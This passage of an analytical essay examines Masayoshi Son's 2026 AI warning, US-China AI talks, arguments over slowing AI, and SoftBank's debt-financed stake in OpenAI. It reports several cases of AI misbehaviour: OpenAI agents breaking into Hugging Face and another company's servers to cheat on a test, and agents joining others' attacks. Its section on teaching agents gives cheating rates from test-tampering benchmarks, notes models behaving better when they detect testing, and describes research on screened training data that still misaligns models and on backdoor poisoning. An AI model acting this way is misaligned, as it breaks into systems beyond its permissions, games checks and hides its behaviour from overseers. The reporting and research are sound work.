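The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk about AI. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a meeting in New York on 20 September between the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier He Lifeng. Four days later China's commerce ministry said the countries had held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI outside those consultations, in Geneva in May 2024.

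Xi Jinping then visited Trump in Washington. On 26 September, eight days before Son spoke, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. It would cover the technology's benefits as well as its risks, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

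When Son asked countries to build trust, the two that matter most had just taken a small step toward it. He may have had that step in mind, though no account of his speech mentions it.

An incident channel could help keep governments from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into an American company, and five days passed between the company's disclosure and OpenAI's confirmation that the agents were its own. If they had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have spent those days looking at what seemed to be a sophisticated attack from American computers. A quick message that it was a runaway test might have kept them from retaliating, but only if they trusted the sender, since a government that had ordered a real attack could send the same message.

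Bessent said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly when a model from its own country is involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold, each government can decide for itself that an embarrassing incident is not serious enough to report. A government also cannot report incidents that its companies have not noticed or disclosed to it.

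Presidents Trump and Xi disagree about limits on AI itself. At their September summit, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulation, while Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

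Xi's position sounds closer to Son's, but "human control" is easy to endorse until somebody defines it. A Chinese government that directs its AI companies closely may mean control by the state, which would not reassure people who worry about repression. Trump's objection also has some merit, because an agreement that slowed American companies and that China secretly ignored would leave the United States with the worst outcome in the table.

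Talks among more countries have produced less on limiting AI. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, but Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology. The United States does accept looser cooperation. The White House science office lists a consensus statement by innovation ministers of the G20, which includes China and India, from 2 September 2026, and a technology agreement with Finland from late October. Kratsios was still signing countries up for shared projects that month, and there was no sign that he had softened his opposition to centralised control.

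### The lesson of arms control

People who think cooperation is naive can point to the history of nuclear and biological weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union did not trust the offer, rejected it and tested a bomb three years later. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. If countries expect more power from superintelligence than from either of those weapons, the temptation to cheat should be greater.

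But the same two countries also limited their missiles while thousands of them were pointed at each other. The agreements of 1972 relied on satellites to check compliance, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further and let inspectors visit bases on the other side's territory. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Ronald Reagan liked to quote a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". The agreements depended mostly on verification, so neither government had to believe that the other was honest.

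Son wants countries to trust one another first so that they can control AI. The superpowers instead began by agreeing on things they could check, and whatever trust they had came later. The biological weapons treaty failed just as the game predicts when *d* is close to zero.

Repetition also helped. A country that broke a missile treaty could expect its rival to start building again. If the countries repeatedly play the version of the game in which racing alone is worth 5 and there is no penalty, a country that races while the other restrains gains 1 point in that round. If its rival then races in every later round, the country gets 2 points a round instead of 4. Restraint pays if the chance of another round is always greater than one in three, and if each country expects the other to restrain for as long as it does so itself.

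The first country to build superintelligence might gain a permanent advantage or lose control of it for good, and in either case nobody could retaliate later. This is the best reason to doubt the comparison with missiles, because no single new missile in the 1970s would have ended the contest. The comparison holds up better for the years before superintelligence, when countries keep releasing new models and one that cheats still has to face its rival the next year. Any agreement would probably have to come in that period.

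AI is also harder to limit than missiles because, unlike missiles, it has many civilian uses. The chips that train a dangerous model can also run systems for hospitals and banks. Missile treaties could cap the number of missiles, but an AI treaty would have to restrict a few uses while allowing nearly all others. Arms control in general has also weakened, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

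The most encouraging precedent is a modest agreement from September 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Neither gave up any weapons, and each had its own reasons not to start a war by mistake. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced is much the same idea, and it does not require either man to change his mind about regulation. Eight months after the 1971 agreement, the superpowers signed their first agreements limiting missiles. Son expects superintelligence within two years, but the superpowers did not let inspectors onto each other's missile bases until 1988, 25 years after setting up a hotline.

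## Son's case against slowing AI down

Son opposes slowing AI development, even though a slowdown would give governments more time to reach the kind of agreement he called for in his Kyoto speech. In an interview published about nine days later, he argued that technical progress is itself the solution to AI's dangers.

### The Blackstone interview

Son was a guest on Inside Blackstone, an interview series by the American investment firm Blackstone. The firm's *Insights* page lists the episode as "Superintelligence, AI Investing, and the Future of Robotics", without a date or transcript. Blackstone stands to gain from AI's growth, since it manages about $200 billion of data centres and owns shares in OpenAI, according to 金融界's *黑石CEO揭秘AI投资转折点* (2026).

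The fullest written account is in Chinese, Wallstreetcn's (华尔街见闻) *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*. It reads like a machine translation. In one sentence it has Son saying he wants to protect bad AI agents, when he almost certainly meant protecting people from them. His argument is clear enough, but the text is a poor source for his exact words.

NextBigWhat's English summary, dated 13 October and published with the video, also reports that Son opposed slowing AI down, but it is less reliable about who said what. It credits Son with predictions about longer lives and lessons by smartphone that 华尔街见闻 attributes to Blackstone's head, Stephen Schwarzman, who spoke after the interview. It also has Son discussing the garage-door company Chamberlain as a portfolio company, but Blackstone owns it.

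In the Blackstone interview, Son gave his age as 69, which he turned on 11 August. Blackstone therefore recorded the interview between that date and 13 October, possibly before he spoke in Kyoto on 4 October, so it can't show that he took back his warning.

As on earlier occasions, someone other than Son brought up the danger. The host, Christine Anderson, mentioned a stream of news about AI risks and added that OpenAI itself had said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed. She asked Son whether he agreed.

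Son did not dispute OpenAI's assessment, but he said he was not in favour of slowing down and gave three reasons. Societies had made rules for cars, such as stopping at red lights and not driving drunk, and would have to do the same for AI. People would have to use technology to defend themselves against cyberattacks and badly behaved agents. They would also have to teach agents what is wrong, so that these would be kind as well as powerful. He concluded that everyone should go all out, with good intentions.

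### Who wanted to slow down in 2026

Anthropic had raised the subject on 4 June, in a statement about AI that builds its own successors. The company said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. Asianet Newsable's *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner* (2026) also quotes its caveat that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up. Anthropic did not announce a pause, and it has kept releasing models.

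By mid-September, the heads of leading American AI developers were warning that they might need to slow down for safety, according to *SoftBank and Kioxia Drop on US AI Warnings* (2026), AsiaAI.FYI's digest of a Japanese news report. The warnings alarmed investors, and SoftBank's shares fell sharply on 14 September. The digest does not name or quote the executives. A 华尔街见闻 headline from the same day reported Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the risks were real but that nobody needed to shut everything down. Another headline ten days later reported Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, as saying that engineering could solve the safety problems. Son's answer to Anderson was much like Huang's.

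Some employees thought Anthropic and OpenAI were not careful enough. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson had also left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

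Yoshua Bengio then urged other safety-minded staff to leave too, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). His advice carries a smaller version of the risk in Anthropic's caveat. If the most careful people leave a company that keeps developing AI, less careful people will build its next model.

The statement Anderson read to Son is the hardest of these for him to dismiss, because it came from OpenAI, the company in which he has invested most. But it was rather mild, since a developer that cannot justify maximum speed might still justify going almost as fast. OpenAI had already tried something stronger when it suspended part of its training for two weeks that summer. "Slowing down" can mean a short halt after an accident, a few more months of testing before each release, a legal limit on computing power or a worldwide ban. Son did not distinguish between these in his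 reply, at least as translated.

### How the warning and the refusal fit together

Son can consistently believe that superintelligence may be very dangerous and that nobody should delay it. He only has to believe that delay would not make it safer, or that the disadvantages of delay would outweigh the added safety. Similarly, a doctor can warn that an operation is dangerous but advise against postponing it because the patient is getting worse.

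Whether delay makes AI safer depends largely on whether safety work advances with time or with new models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers will build five more generations of models before superintelligence and need 120 units of safety work by then. Researchers produce 20 units a year however quickly new models arrive, and each generation adds 10 more by giving them better tools and new behaviour to study. If a generation takes six months, they produce 100 units in two and a half years, which is too few. If it takes a year, they produce 150 in five years, which is enough.

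If time instead adds nothing and each generation brings 25 units, researchers finish with 125 units at either speed, and a slowdown only postpones the benefits. Son's claim that progress supplies the solutions amounts to this second case, while Anthropic's wish to let alignment research "keep up" makes sense only in something like the first.

Some evidence supports Son's view. Nobody could study how hundreds of capable agents conspire until such agents existed, and investigators of the Hugging Face break-in needed an AI model to read the transcripts. But each of Son's three remedies depends partly on people who work at a human pace. Legislatures do not pass laws faster because a model has improved, and researchers still have to understand a result before they can rely on it.

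### How cars became safer

Son has compared AI with cars since at least 2023. In June of that year, he cited traffic law to argue for regulating AI. In October, he told SoftBank's customers that rejecting AI was like telling people not to "drive a car or use electricity", Fortune reports.

The history of cars partly supports him. In the United States, traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and about 1.2 in 2024. In Japan, deaths fell from 16,765 in 1970 to 2,663 in 2024, even though many more people were driving. Both countries kept making cars throughout. Most of the decline came from better roads, brakes, licences, seat belts and drink-driving laws, and engineers could hardly have designed a good seat belt before there were crashes to study.

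A British Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament relaxed the rules in 1896, once it was clear that they suited heavy steam engines better than the new motor cars. Legislators can easily get the rules wrong when they regulate a technology before they know how people will use it, and a slowdown of AI could go wrong in the same way.

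But cars became safer slowly. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. The American government required belts in new cars from 1968, and New York became the first state to make adults wear them in 1984. Through much of that time, traffic crashes killed about 50,000 Americans a year. Son expects superintelligence within about two years, so legislators would have only months to learn how to make it safe, a process that took decades with cars.

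Son's method would also need accidents that a society can recover from, as it can from a car crash. Suppose it takes 100 serious AI accidents to arrive at good rules. If each has a 1% chance of becoming an irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each has a one in 10,000 chance, society gets through with about 99% probability. The method can therefore work very well or very badly, depending on a probability that nobody knows. The accidents of 2026 were all recoverable, which is some support for using the method with present models, but much weaker support for using it with a system that might resist correction.

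Some damage is also hard to see as it happens. From 1923, American oil companies added lead to petrol to make engines run better. Five workers at a refinery died the following year, and in 1925 the maker suspended sales while a government committee examined the additive. The committee had about seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban and asked for longer studies, which the government left largely to the industry. Sales resumed, and the United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

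Both sides can use this case. The technology's progress did not expose the harm by itself, because lead poisons people gradually and, unlike a car crash, leaves no visible wreckage. But the pause did not help either, because it ended before anyone had done the research that would have justified it. A pause in AI development would need a list of questions to answer and some idea of which answers would end the pause.

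### Racing attackers to the patch

An incident soon after the interview appeared tested Son's second argument. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. In this case, defenders with strong AI found the flaws before attackers did, which is what Son hopes for.

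However, news of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would be ready before most sites had installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

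A patch protects only the sites whose owners install it. Suppose the number of unpatched sites halves every *h* days after a patch is released, and attacks begin *t* days after the release. The share of sites still exposed when the attacks begin is then ½ raised to the power *t*/*h*. The table shows how this share changes when either the attackers or the site owners speed up.

| | Half the remaining sites patch every | Attacks begin after | Sites still exposed |
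|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 days | 2 days | 82% |
| Both sides twice as fast | 3.5 days | 1 day | 82% |
| Only attackers twice as fast | 7 days | 1 day | 91% |
| Only defenders twice as fast | 3.5 days | 2 days | 67% |
| Only attackers slowed to half speed | 7 days | 4 days | 67% |

The share of sites exposed depends only on the ratio of the two times. If AI speeds up attackers and defenders by the same factor, that share stays the same. If it speeds up only the attackers, about 85,000 more sites in a million are exposed on the first day of the attack.

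AI probably favours attackers at this stage. A model may help an attacker work out within hours what flaw a patch repairs. It can write the patch just as quickly, but it can't make the owner of a neglected website install it. Automatic updates would help more than a better model, and so would replacing old code with code that rules out whole classes of flaw. Son could fairly cite that replacement as progress that supports his case.

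A slowdown in new models would give defenders more time only if it also slowed attackers, who can keep using the models they already have. The slowdown might hurt defenders if auditors had to wait for a model that could find the next flaw. For computer security, the better policy may be to let defenders use each new model first. This would delay general release by a few weeks or months without stopping research, so Son could accept it without giving up much.

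Other defences take far longer. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took most of the year. A superintelligence might have designed it in minutes, but that would have saved only a few days. If someone used AI to make a new virus, Son's principle of meeting technology with technology would leave nearly everyone exposed for months.

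### Teaching agents to behave

Son's third remedy is to raise AI agents as one would raise people. His June letter expresses a similar idea in its wish for superintelligence "guided by wisdom". Training can change how agents behave, and there are now measurements of how well developers have done this.

In early December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers how often AI agents cheat at their tasks. An agent told to repair a program might cheat by altering the test that checks the repair. The tracker gives cheating rates for five well-known models across 25 scenarios.

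| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures are encouraging for Son. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as Astra, so capable agents don't have to cheat frequently. The three models with the lowest rates are also among the most capable on the market, so ability and good behaviour can improve together. OpenAI has presumably learned something since July, when its agents broke into another company's servers to cheat on a test.

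They also show how uneven the teaching is. Google's two models behave very differently, and a customer who wants a cheap agent may choose one that cheats in most of its runs. Son is right that people must teach agents to be good, but competition does not guarantee that every developer will do so. Someone with bad intentions can also pick the model that behaves worst.

Even a 0.8% cheating rate matters when companies run agents in huge numbers. If runs were independent, an agent with that rate would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. The rate may be much lower in ordinary work, since people who test for cheating usually choose tasks that tempt agents to do it. It could also be higher, because frontier models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better. Agents that work together are also not independent, and at Hugging Face, most of those that saw others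 attacking joined in.

Developers also can't always tell what they have taught a model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned. The researchers told Claude to write such data for a small research model and let it practise against the screening. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

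*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself could create a backdoor in a small model when mixed with clean, contrasting data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The contrast may help the model learn when to misbehave. Both experiments deliberately sabotaged small models, so neither shows that frontier models have hidden faults of this kind. But they show that a developer could train a model carefully, check the training data and still be wrong about the result.

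Son's comparison with bringing up people is also less reassuring than he intends. In 2023 he told shareholders that a few per cent of people are always bad. Nearly all of those people had parents or teachers who told them not to steal. In Seoul in December 2025 he said that people should stop thinking they could teach AI at all. MEXC's *Masayoshi Son warns that humans cannot manage or teach AI* (2025) attributes this account to Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser, who may have made the remark stronger than it was. If Kim reported it accurately, Son has either changed his mind or believes that people can teach agents now but will lose the ability later. In the second case, people would have to finish teaching them before superintelligence arrives, which is a reason to want more time.

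### What a year's delay would be worth

Son wants superintelligence to cure diseases such as the cancer that killed his father, and a cure delayed by a year would come too late for many patients. This is a serious answer to people who want to slow AI down, who argue that the possible loss is permanent, whereas the benefits would still be there a year later.

About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a quarter of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to around 15 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the probability of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9.8%.

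That reduction is small for anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate and impossible for someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1%. Many people who oppose a slowdown think the risk is tiny, and given that view, they are right to oppose one. Son can't easily use this argument, because he has called superintelligence super dangerous and said in 2023 that it could be more frightening than the atomic bomb. To be consistent, he has to believe that a year's delay would hardly reduce the danger or would increase it.

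A badly designed pause in AI development could make the next step more dangerous. Suppose developers stop training new models for two years while the supply of chips triples each year. The first model after the pause could then use nine times as much computing power as the last one before it. Researchers would miss the models in between, whose smaller failures might have warned them. A gradual slowdown would avoid most of this problem, and a pause would probably also reduce orders for chips, which would make the jump smaller.

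The more common objection, which Anthropic conceded in June, is that rivals would not slow down. A careful developer that stops alone gives up its influence over the technology and may leave the lead to a company that tests less. Countries face the same coordination problem. Son seems to see business as a race too. "He who strikes first wins," he said in June when explaining why SoftBank should build data centres on Earth now instead of waiting for somebody to put them in orbit (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Softbank CEO dismisses Elon Musk's extraterrestrial data center idea*).

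The objection is strong against a long halt by one company but weaker against a short halt by several, because a group that is ahead can pause briefly without losing its lead. If the American developers as a group were eight months ahead of everyone else, they could take four extra months to test a worrying model and still be in front. They compete closely with one another, so none of them is likely to do this voluntarily. But a government that can take Anthropic's models off the market, as Washington did in June, could require all of them to delay at the same time.

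Scientists have also paused research without a government ordering it. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined the genes of different organisms, and their colleagues largely complied. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for starting again, with stricter containment for riskier work. The pause lasted months, had a clear purpose and did not prevent the growth of a large biotechnology industry. It was easier to arrange than an AI pause would be, since few laboratories could do the experiments and nobody had yet invested billions in them.

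Son does not say in either account of the interview that rivals would race ahead during a slowdown, although this is probably the best argument available to him. It would have fit awkwardly with his appeal in Kyoto for countries to trust each other. If they did, each would have less reason to fear that the others would go on without it, and a slowdown would be easier to agree on.

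## SoftBank's stake in OpenAI and the weight of the warning

A slowdown in AI would probably cost SoftBank a lot of money, which gives Son an obvious reason to oppose one. It also gives him a reason not to alarm people about AI, yet he did so in Kyoto. The warning's credibility depends partly on whether he risked anything by giving it.

### What SoftBank owns

SoftBank began investing in OpenAI in September 2024. It had invested $34.6 billion by February 2026, when it agreed to add $30 billion. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists three payments of $10 billion, scheduled for 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. SoftBank's November results confirmed that it had made all three, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). That brought its total investment to $64.6 billion, for about 13% of OpenAI.

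A 10% loss on the sum invested would be about $6.5 billion, but the stake is now worth much more than SoftBank paid. OpenAI obtained $122 billion in commitments in that funding round, which valued it at $852 billion, according to 中央社's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026). At that price, a 13% share is worth about $111 billion, which gives SoftBank a paper gain of roughly $46 billion. A 10% fall in OpenAI's valuation would reduce the value of the stake by $11 billion. The valuation would have to drop by about 42%, to just under $500 billion, before the stake was worth less than SoftBank paid. SoftBank revalues the shares every quarter and counts any change as a profit or loss.

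These are paper values, because OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. A new funding round could change them. IT之家's *软银完成对OpenAI最后一笔投资，300亿美元承诺全部到位* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was looking for at least $30 billion more. SoftBank had hoped that a stock market listing would bring in cash, and OpenAI had been preparing for one that could come as early as September. But Reuters' *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026) reports that Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. SoftBank therefore ends the year with a huge holding that it can't easily sell.

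### How SoftBank paid for it

Much of the money is borrowed. In September SoftBank sold $11.1 billion of high-yield bonds, or junk bonds, which pay more interest because rating agencies think the borrower is more likely than most to default. It was the largest such sale by any company, slightly more than the $10.9 billion that the French telecoms firm Numericable raised in 2014, according to Gulf Times' *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026). Reuters reports in *SoftBank issues $11.1 billion in bonds in OpenAI financing push* (2026) that SoftBank needed the money for its last $10 billion payment to OpenAI.

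SoftBank also borrowed from banks and from the Japanese public. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bank loans, and *We'll Pay 4.75% a Year* (Seo, 2026) describes the bonds for individual investors.

| Borrowing in 2026 | Amount | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan, March | $30 billion drawn, out of $40 billion available | Short-term; since repaid | Stanciuc, 每经网 |
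| Margin loan, summer | $10 billion | Secured on the OpenAI stake | Stanciuc |
| Bonds for individuals, September | ¥1 trillion ($6.3 billion) | 7 years at 4.75% | Seo, Gulf Times |
| Loan from about 20 banks, September | $11.87 billion | 2 years | Stanciuc |
| High-yield bonds, September | $11.1 billion | 3½ to 7½ years at 7.125% to 9.75% | Gulf Times |

Interest on the high-yield bonds alone comes to about $1 billion a year. In 2021 SoftBank paid between 2.125% and 5.25% on similar bonds. In August 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, offered 5.2% on a bond about as long as SoftBank's longest. If SoftBank borrowed at 9.75% to buy OpenAI shares, and kept borrowing at that rate to pay the interest, the shares would have to double in value by 2034 to cover the debt.

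Alex Clavel, who runs the SoftBank subsidiary that manages the Vision Funds, told Reuters that 9.75% is "very reasonable" given how much OpenAI has gained in value. He said SoftBank borrows largely because it does not want to sell assets it expects to keep rising. David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, compared the strategy to roulette, saying SoftBank used to spread its bets over many numbers and has now bet everything on red or black.

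To avoid losing everything, SoftBank aims to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times and below 35% in an emergency. But OpenAI and the chip designer Arm make up three-quarters of those holdings, according to Mark Chapman of the research firm CreditSights. Suppose SoftBank's net debt were 20% of its holdings (an invented figure). If Arm and OpenAI both lost 30% of their value, that share would rise to about 26%, and if they lost 60%, it would rise to about 36%. SoftBank would then have to sell assets at a bad time or exceed its own emergency limit.

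Makiko Yoshimura of S&P Global Ratings is less worried. She wrote that Arm's strong share price has supported SoftBank's credit, so the delay to OpenAI's listing does no immediate damage. But investors have become more nervous. Insuring $10 million of SoftBank's debt against default cost more than $400,000 a year in late September, up from about $280,000 in June.

### The share fall of 14 September

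SoftBank's shares fell 13.2% on Monday 14 September, according to AsiaAI.FYI. Over the weekend, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development. At SoftBank's October value of about ¥30 trillion, a fall of that size would be about ¥4 trillion, or $25 billion. Son is by far the largest shareholder, with roughly 30%, so his share of the loss would be more than $7 billion.

Both Stanciuc and Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) connect the fall with those calls, but SoftBank had other news that day. Bloomberg reported that it had taken the $11.87 billion loan, which was larger than planned. By the next morning 华尔街见闻 had a headline about OpenAI not listing that year, to the effect that Altman could wait but Son could not. The shares had also risen 22% in the previous week, according to the German market report *SoftBank-Aktie -14%*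 (2026). Even after the fall they were about 6% higher than before that rise, and some investors may have been taking profits.

Still, fear of a slowdown probably caused much of the drop, because companies with no part in SoftBank's loans fell too. The memory-chip maker Kioxia lost 9.8% and its South Korean competitor SK Hynix lost 5.3%. Both sell chips that AI data centres need.

No news report seems to have linked any move in SoftBank's shares to the Kyoto remark three weeks later. On 14 October Reuters published a long article about investors' worries over SoftBank, whose shares had by then fallen 38% from their June record. It covers the debt, the delayed listing and competition from other AI companies, but not the warning. Investors had good reason to treat the two events differently, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down their own companies, while Son had asked countries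 to trust one another.

### Whether Son spoke against his interest

People tend to believe a statement that hurts the person who makes it, since he probably wouldn't say it unless he thought it was true. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that Son seriously fears superintelligence in the wrong hands, and that if he does, he has a 60% chance of mentioning it in Kyoto. If the warning would damage SoftBank, Son might have only a 10% chance of giving it without the fear, so hearing it should raise the listener's estimate from 50% to 86%. If the warning is harmless to SoftBank and suits the occasion, that chance might be 40%, and the estimate should rise only to 60%.

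The argument that Son's warning was financially costly rests mainly on what happened on 14 September. Son might well have preferred to talk about robots, since he had seen that talk of danger could hurt SoftBank's shares, and Altman's safety concerns had already delayed the listing he was counting on. SoftBank will also need lenders again, because the $11.87 billion loan runs for only two years.

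But by the time he spoke in Kyoto, SoftBank had already sold its bonds and, three days earlier, made its last payment to OpenAI. He may also mind a falling market less than most investors do. In June he said that a correction in AI would be "the best investment opportunity to me", according to Tangermann (2026), in *Softbank CEO Who's Invested $64 Billion in OpenAI*. (That is easier to say than to act on, because SoftBank's lenders might not want to pay for more shares during a crash.)

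Some of Son's interests favour giving the warning. If someone used AI to cause a disaster, governments might restrict the whole industry, and SoftBank would lose far more than it could from one cautious remark. A fire insurer has the same kind of motive when it warns customers about bad wiring. The insurer is honest and probably right, but the warning also serves its own interests.

Jacob Coxon and David Robinson sacrificed much more for their warnings than Son did, giving up their jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn. Son's warning would be more like theirs if he gave it to bond investors just before a sale, or told shareholders to accept a later listing and lower returns for safety.

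### Danger as a selling point

A more cynical explanation is that the warning is advertising. Only an extremely powerful product could be "super dangerous", so stressing the danger also stresses the power. Son based both his warning and his economic forecast in Kyoto on the same exponential growth.

SoftBank needs people to believe in that growth. In his June letter, Son set a target of ¥1 quadrillion for the group's net assets in 2042, up from ¥74 trillion. They would have to grow almost 18% a year for sixteen years, which is hard to imagine unless AI becomes extraordinarily valuable. Dan Baker, an analyst at Morningstar, told Reuters that current prices reflect an assumption that AI will take over much of the mental work people now do. If that happens, he said, it is hard to see SoftBank's investments failing.

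This explanation is weakened by the fact that talk of danger seems to deter investors. When the heads of two AI companies talked about it in September, investors sold their shares. Son's speeches to shareholders in June and to customers in July were also better occasions for such a sales pitch, but the reports of them include no warning. He gave the warning to scientists and government officials instead.

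Some of those officials might be customers in a sense, because governments decide who can build large data centres and connect them to the grid. SoftBank is working with the American government on a planned site in Ohio with ten gigawatts of computing and as much power generation. It also plans five gigawatts of data centres in France. Officials who believe that superintelligence is coming, and that it must not fall into the wrong hands, may be keener to have it built at home by a company they know. The advertising explanation will look much more plausible if Son starts telling governments that the danger is a reason to choose SoftBank or OpenAI, but he doesn't do so in any account of the Kyoto speech.

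### A warning that asks nothing of SoftBank

The simplest explanation is that Son's warning did not threaten his own interests. "The wrong hands" are presumably not his or Altman's, and he asked countries, not companies, to act. In the accounts of the speech, he proposes no duties for AI developers or the people who finance them. Constantin makes much the same point by writing "The spending has not slowed" directly after describing Son's investments in OpenAI.

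One objection is that countries can control AI only by controlling AI companies. SoftBank told investors that pressure for regulation might grow, and strict rules could delay OpenAI's models or limit where it sells them. In June the American government showed that it could take a developer's best models off the market. If Son wants governments to have more of this power, his appeal could cost SoftBank money.

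How regulation would affect OpenAI depends on the rules, though. OpenAI competes with low-cost Chinese developers, and a rule that kept powerful AI away from untrustworthy countries or stopped companies from publishing model weights would hurt those competitors more than OpenAI. A rule requiring every frontier model to pass an outside test before release would affect OpenAI directly. Son's warning is compatible with either kind of rule, so it does not commit him to anything that would hurt SoftBank.

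Son could have been more specific in the Blackstone interview, when Christine Anderson raised OpenAI's own doubts about safety, but none of his three remedies included a requirement for OpenAI in particular.

None of this makes Son insincere. Most people who call for peace at a conference mean it, even though they rarely propose a treaty. But a sincere speaker with nothing to lose would have said much the same, so the remark is weak evidence of how strongly Son feels.

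### What SoftBank could do itself

The SoftBank group promised "responsible AI" in 2024, and its Japanese telephone company, SoftBank Corp., has had an AI ethics policy since 2022, with principles such as fairness, safety and privacy. Such a policy can govern how SoftBank uses AI and what it sells, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's laboratories, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

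To affect those, SoftBank would need influence over OpenAI. OpenAI has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, so its directors have to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove those directors, so a 13% stake does not by itself let SoftBank choose one. When SoftBank Group announced the $30 billion investment, it gave the price, the dates and the type of shares, but mentioned no board seat and no say over safety. The contract may include more.

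A shareholder of this size could also make its next payment conditional on independent testing before each release, or on prompt notice whenever agents break out of a test. SoftBank had little opportunity to set such conditions on the $30 billion after it signed in February. It made the final payment on schedule, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into another company. SoftBank was presumably bound by contract to pay, so the payment is poor evidence that it did not care.

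OpenAI is seeking new money, which gives SoftBank another chance to act on Son's warning. If SoftBank joins the round and publicly asks for safety conditions, people should take the warning considerably more seriously. If it invests again without mentioning safety, that would support the view that Son meant the warning for other people, although investors also make demands in private.

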